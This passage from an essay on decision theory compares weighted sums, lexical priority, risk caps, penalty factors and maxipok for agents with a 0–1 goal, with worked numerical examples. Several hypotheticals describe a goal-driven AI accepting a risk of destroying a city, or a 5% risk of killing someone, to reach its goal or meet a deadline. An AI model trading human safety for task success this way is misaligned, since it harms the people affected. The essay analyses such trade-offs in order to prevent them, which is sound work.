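| Weighted sum | the expected value of g + kv | meets | meets |
| Lexical priority | the goal probability, then expected v if there is an exact tie | meets | fails |
| Cap on risk | expected v, among lotteries with a high enough goal probability | fails | fails |
| Penalty factor | the expected value of g times a factor that shrinks with each bad action | meets | meets |

### Weighted sums

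The simplest method gives each outcome the utility g + kv, where g is the 0–1 goal, v measures the other values, and k is a positive number. The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, so all the axioms hold. But the utility usually takes more than two values, and one unit of v is worth an increase of k in the probability of achieving the goal.

Suppose the parcel recipient also cares about postage. Express costs £12 and has a 0.9 probability of achieving her goal, standard costs £5 and has a 0.6 probability, and economy costs £2 and has a 0.2 probability. If she values each pound at one percentage point of probability, the services score 0.78, 0.55 and 0.18, and she chooses express. If she values each pound at five points, they score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10, and she chooses standard.

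A weighted sum can also stop an agent from treating all failures alike. In the previous section, an AI preferred a plan with a 0.501 chance of success to one with a 0.500 chance, although the first plan would destroy a city if it failed. If the sum subtracts k for destroying the city, the first plan's expected utility falls by 0.499k, so the AI prefers the second plan when k is above about 0.002. If k is above 1, the AI will never choose certain destruction of the city, because the probability of reaching the goal can't rise by more than 1. But it will still accept a small risk to the city for a large enough increase in that probability.

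### Lexical priority

An agent might instead refuse to give up any probability of reaching the goal for any gain in v. Under this rule, called lexical priority, the agent compares goal probabilities first and considers v only if those probabilities are exactly equal.

This ranking satisfies independence. Mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportion multiplies the gaps in goal probability and expected v by the same positive number, so the order of the two lotteries doesn't change.

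Continuity fails. Let A meet the goal with v = 0, B miss it with v = 1, and C miss it with v = 0. The agent ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C. A mixture of A and C with any chance of A is more likely than B to meet the goal, so it is better than B. With no chance of A, the mixture is just C, which is worse than B. So no mixture is exactly as good as B, and none with both weights above 0 is worse than B. The version of continuity that requires the set of weights on A at which the mixture is at least as good as B to be closed also fails, because that set is (0, 1].

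No function that gives each lottery a single number can represent this ranking. For every goal probability below 1, there are two lotteries with that probability but different expected v, so such a function would give them different numbers, which form the ends of an interval. The intervals for different goal probabilities could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

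In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that a list of utilities can replace the single number. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his theorem, a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be given a list of utilities such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of the first entry, breaks ties by the expected value of the second, and so on. In the example, A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0, 0). A list with one entry is an ordinary VNM utility. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) gives a simpler derivation.

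We can rescale the entries, as we can ordinary utilities, and add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one without changing the agent's ranking. For example, we can replace v with v + 100g because the agent considers v only when the goal probabilities are equal. Adding even a tiny multiple of v to g would change the ranking, because the agent would then weigh v against g instead of always putting g first.

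Over a fixed list of options, however, the two methods can agree. Suppose v runs from 0 to 1 and every option's goal probability is a whole number of percentage points. A weighted sum with k = 0.005 then makes the same choices as lexical priority, because v can add at most 0.005, which is less than the smallest gap of 0.01. The methods can disagree if someone adds an option whose goal probability is only 0.001 lower than another's. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note that a single reward may be enough for a particular task in a known environment.

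### Safety first

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the list has, but Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom, Safety First, that leads to exactly two. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any lottery that could produce it is worse than every lottery that couldn't. If the agent also satisfies continuity among safe lotteries, and is not indifferent between all of them, its utility is (0, u(x)) for each safe outcome x and (−1, 0) for the unsafe one. Adding 1 to the first entry turns that entry into a 0–1 utility whose goal is safety. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a similar theorem, which assumes continuity on only part of the set of lotteries.

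Safety First treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so it covers only some cases of lexical priority. It does not cover A, B and C above, because B and C both miss the goal but differ in v.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of events. With the memorylessness axiom from the section on steps towards a goal, each event e has a reward r(e) and a multiplier γ(e). If e is safe and doesn't end the process, the second entry for e followed by a sequence τ is

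P(τ is safe) · r(e) + γ(e) · (second entry for τ).

If the rest of the sequence is 90% likely to be safe, a reward of 10 now counts as only 9, because a later accident would cancel the reward by making the whole history as bad as any other unsafe one.

They also prove that in a process with finitely many states, an agent with lexical priorities has a policy that is best from every starting state and never chooses at random, as is true for ordinary rewards. The proof assumes that every entry has a discount below 1, so the theorem as stated does not cover their formula for safety, which uses a discount of exactly 1 on the first entry.

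### How often does the second value matter?

Under lexical priority, v rarely affects a choice while success is uncertain, because exact ties are rare. The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of someone who prefers green socks to red but cares infinitely more about becoming immortal. If she can't tell which socks make immortality more likely, she should usually keep thinking instead of choosing by colour. The post's most plausible exception is an online auction about to close, when there is no more time to think.

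Once success or failure is certain, the AI's choices depend only on the second value, v. If v favours switching off, the paperclip AI would switch off after its deadline, but v wouldn't restrain it before then.

### Is continuity a requirement of rationality?

If continuity is only a convenient assumption, lexical priority may be rational. In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson (2021) considers a planner who can keep a fantastic society, B, or gamble on a marginally better one, A, at the risk of an existential catastrophe, C. Continuity requires the planner to be indifferent between B and the gamble at some nonzero chance of catastrophe. Many people think a planner could reasonably refuse the gamble however small that chance is.

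A common reply is that we take such risks all the time. We cross a busy road to pick up a £5 note, although a car might kill us. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this shows only that taking the risk can be reasonable, while the axiom implies that refusing it at every probability, however small, is unreasonable. They also consider a stronger version of the reply, in which someone who always refuses tiny risks eventually gives up a fortune, one dollar at a time, to avoid what may still be a very small total risk. They answer that a single refusal can be rational even if a policy of refusing would not be.

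The philosopher Larry Temkin described a more troubling conflict. In a sequence of yearly incomes that falls from above $1 million to zero, a dollar at a time, it seems that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar can always make up for a small risk of losing one. Yet no chance of gaining a dollar seems worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that these judgements are inconsistent if betterness is transitive and we can replace a prize in a lottery with an equally good one.

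Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that Temkin's proof assumed expected utility, which already implies continuity, and they give a better proof. Suppose there are five outcomes, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e, where b is as good as some gamble between a and c, c is as good as one between b and d, and d is as good as one between c and e. We can replace d with its gamble inside the gamble for c, then replace c with the result inside the gamble for b. This makes b as good as a compound gamble that can end in e. If each gamble has even odds, the chance of e is ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. A longer sequence makes the chance smaller but never zero.

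An agent with lexical priority accepts transitivity and replacement, so it has to reject one of the small trades. The parcel recipient rejects one at the deadline. If the goal has priority and v is how early the parcel comes, she would not give up a sure arrival at midnight for a gamble between 11:59 p.m. on Friday and 12:01 a.m. on Saturday, whatever the odds. Lexical priority is therefore easiest to defend when the line between success and failure marks a real difference, such as life or death, and hard to defend for incomes, where nothing special happens at any particular dollar. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves suspect that the principle about small trades is at fault, and compare it to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter. Jensen's *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom* (2012) instead treats the result as an unsurprising consequence of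 expected utility theory.

Stefánsson doubts the independence axiom, so he replaces it with weaker assumptions about trade-offs between neighbouring outcomes. He still finds that anyone who accepts these trade-offs must accept some risk of the worst outcome for the smallest improvement. To avoid this, he applies the assumptions only to outcomes above a threshold of catastrophe. He also suggests that people could accept some risk of catastrophe for a large enough improvement, and considers refusing every such risk too extreme. Lexical priority is extreme in this way, because no amount of v can compensate for the slightest loss in the probability of achieving the goal.

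*VNM expected utility theory* proposes keeping the axiom but reinterpreting it. On this reading, VNM preferences include only those strong enough to compare with the strongest ones at stake. Indifference between two options means only that the agent won't sacrifice any chance of something important to get one over the other. For example, someone can prefer green socks to another colour even though both have the same VNM utility when immortality is also at stake. A 0–1 utility could likewise describe an agent's strong preferences and leave weaker ones to break ties.

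Exploitation is another possible argument for continuity. Suppose the goal is lost but the agent still has £100, and someone offers a one-in-a-billion chance of the goal for the £100. An agent that gives the goal lexical priority accepts, and would accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance. This violates a principle in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* against following a plan that an exploiter can make arbitrarily likely to leave you worse off by a fixed amount, when you could have walked away. A defender of lexical priority can reply that the £100 buys a chance of what the agent values most.

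Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent who wants only to have had a chance at a title shows that some rules that violate continuity are foolish. But a commenter on his post, *Continuity axiom of vNM*, objected that continuity should count as a requirement of rationality only if it is necessary for ruling out foolish choices, not just sufficient. Lexical priority also violates continuity, but it is less foolish because it never ignores a difference in the probability of the goal.

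### Caps on the probability of harm

A cap allows the agent to take a limited amount of risk. Suppose the goal is to avoid harm, and the agent maximises v among lotteries with at most a 1% chance of harm. It prefers every lottery within the cap to every lottery that exceeds it.

Let L have a 2% chance of harm and an expected v of 1, and let M have no chance of harm and an expected v of 0.5. L exceeds the cap, so the agent prefers M. Mix each in equal parts with N, a harmless lottery with an expected v of 0. The mixture with L has a 1% chance of harm and an expected v of 0.5. The mixture with M has no chance of harm and an expected v of 0.25. Both are within the cap, so the agent prefers the mixture with L. This reversal violates even the weak form of independence.

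The agent may also want to randomise. A coin toss between L and M has a 1% chance of harm and an expected v of 0.75, so the agent prefers it to both L and M. But if the coin selects L, the agent faces a 2% risk and would rather switch to M.

The cap violates continuity too. Let K be the even mixture of L and N, which has exactly a 1% chance of harm. K is better than the even mixture of M and N, which is better than L. But mixing K with any chance of L pushes the chance of harm above the cap, so no such mixture is as good as the mixture of M and N. All three wordings of the axiom fail. Shakerinava and colleagues mention both violations when they compare lexical priority with "constrained" decision processes, which use caps. In those processes, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

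They illustrate the methods with an agent that can take a short path through an unsafe area or a longer path around it. With some numbers added, the choice might look like this:

| Path | Chance of harm | v |
|---|---|---|
| Around the area | 0 | 0.5 |
| Along its edge | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| Straight through | 2% | 1 |

The agent takes the path around under lexical priority and the path along the edge under a 1% cap. Under a weighted sum, it goes around if k is 0.01, along the edge if k is 0.05 and straight through if k is 0.1.

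Once the risk is within the cap, the agent has no reason to reduce it further. The total risk also depends on what the cap covers. If a 1% cap applies separately to each of a hundred independent decisions and the agent uses the full 1% every time, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%.

### A factor for bad actions

Paul W suggested multiplying a 0–1 utility by exp(−bad actions) to implement "some form of deontology", the view that some actions are wrong even if they lead to good results. The product gives each history a number, so ranking lotteries by its expected value satisfies all the axioms. But the factor only penalizes bad actions and does not prohibit them.

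Suppose a plan succeeds with probability 0.9 but involves a minor wrong that counts as 0.1 of a bad action. It scores 0.9 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.814, which is higher than the 0.8 scored by a plan that involves no wrong and succeeds with probability 0.8. In general, committing wrongs that add up to b raises a plan's score if it multiplies the chance of success by more than exp(b).

Each full bad action multiplies the score by about 0.37. A plan that is certain to involve one can therefore score at most 0.37, so an agent will never choose it over a clean plan that is more than 37% likely to succeed. The agent is much less restrained when its clean plan is unlikely to succeed. If that plan has a 1% chance of success, the agent will prefer a plan with three bad actions and a 90% chance, which scores about 0.045. The factor also has no effect on failures, which score 0 however badly the agent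 behaved. Subtracting a penalty for each bad action instead would lower the score of failures too, and would make the utility a weighted sum.

We could keep the utility two-valued by scoring every history with a bad action 0, as in the example of the automated trader. The agent would then treat the risk of a bad action like any other risk of failure. It would accept a 5% risk of killing someone to avoid a 6% risk of missing its deadline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person should evaluate an action with a minuscule risk of doing so. Giving lexical priority to not killing would forbid the agent's trade, but it would also forbid any extra risk of killing, however tiny, for the sake of the deadline.

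### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb applies a 0–1 score to the whole future. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

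Stefánsson says that maxipok violates continuity because it selects the fantastic society B over any gamble between the slightly better society A and the catastrophe C. This is right if the planner still prefers A to B, in which case the rule gives lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe. If the planner cares only about avoiding catastrophe, A and B are tied, and maxipok is an ordinary 0–1 utility that satisfies continuity.

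*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok because acceptable futures can differ greatly in value. In its main example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0 but make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok recommends the government. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The essay divides such a difference into two parts:

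(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b),

where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if there is none, x is the action and b is the alternative. Here the lower risk adds 0.01 × 1 and the worse future subtracts 1 × 0.05, for a net loss of 0.04.

According to the essay, maxipok would be a good guide if almost all possible futures were either nearly worthless or close to one very high value, and if our actions could only move probability between these two groups. A 0–1 utility would then lose little information. But the essay gives reasons to doubt that these conditions hold. For example, a permanent dictator could produce almost any kind of society, and future groups with different values may divide resources between them.

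### Several standards at once

Anyone using maxipok must also decide which outcomes count as acceptable. *Success Maximization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a version for people who are unsure. For each action, they multiply their credence in each standard of success by the probability that the action meets that standard, then add the results. They choose the action with the highest total.

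Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a standard on which nobody may die, and 0.4 in one on which nobody may lose their freedom. One policy meets the first standard with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. Another policy meets them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. Weighting each probability by the credence in its standard gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for the first policy and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64 for the second, so the person chooses the second policy.

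This proposal is ordinary expected utility with a bounded utility function, as a commenter pointed out, although the post presents it as an alternative to expected utility theory. The utility of an outcome is the total credence in the standards that it meets, which here can be 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. The proposal therefore satisfies all the VNM axioms. It has the same structure as the parcel recipient's unknown deadline. If the description of each outcome also includes which standard is correct, the utilities 0 and 1 are enough.

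According to the post, bounded scores make it much less likely that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit will justify almost any action. Any bounded utility has this advantage, which matters especially under moral uncertainty. Maximising expected value across moral theories, a rule Baker (2024) discusses in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, can let an improbable theory with huge stakes dominate a decision. When every theory scores outcomes 0 or 1, a theory with a credence of 0.01 can change the total by at most 0.01.

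Another commenter objected that where each theory draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions is often arbitrary but affects how much influence the theory has. A theory has no influence if none of the available actions meets its standard, or if all of them do. An advocate for a theory could therefore give it more influence by drawing the line so that some available actions pass and others fail, even if the theory implies a different line. The commenter suggested bargaining between theories, as in a parliament, but noted that this would be more complicated. The two scores also don't reflect how much is at stake, so a theory on which an action would be a disaster has no more influence than one with the same credence on which the action is barely unacceptable.
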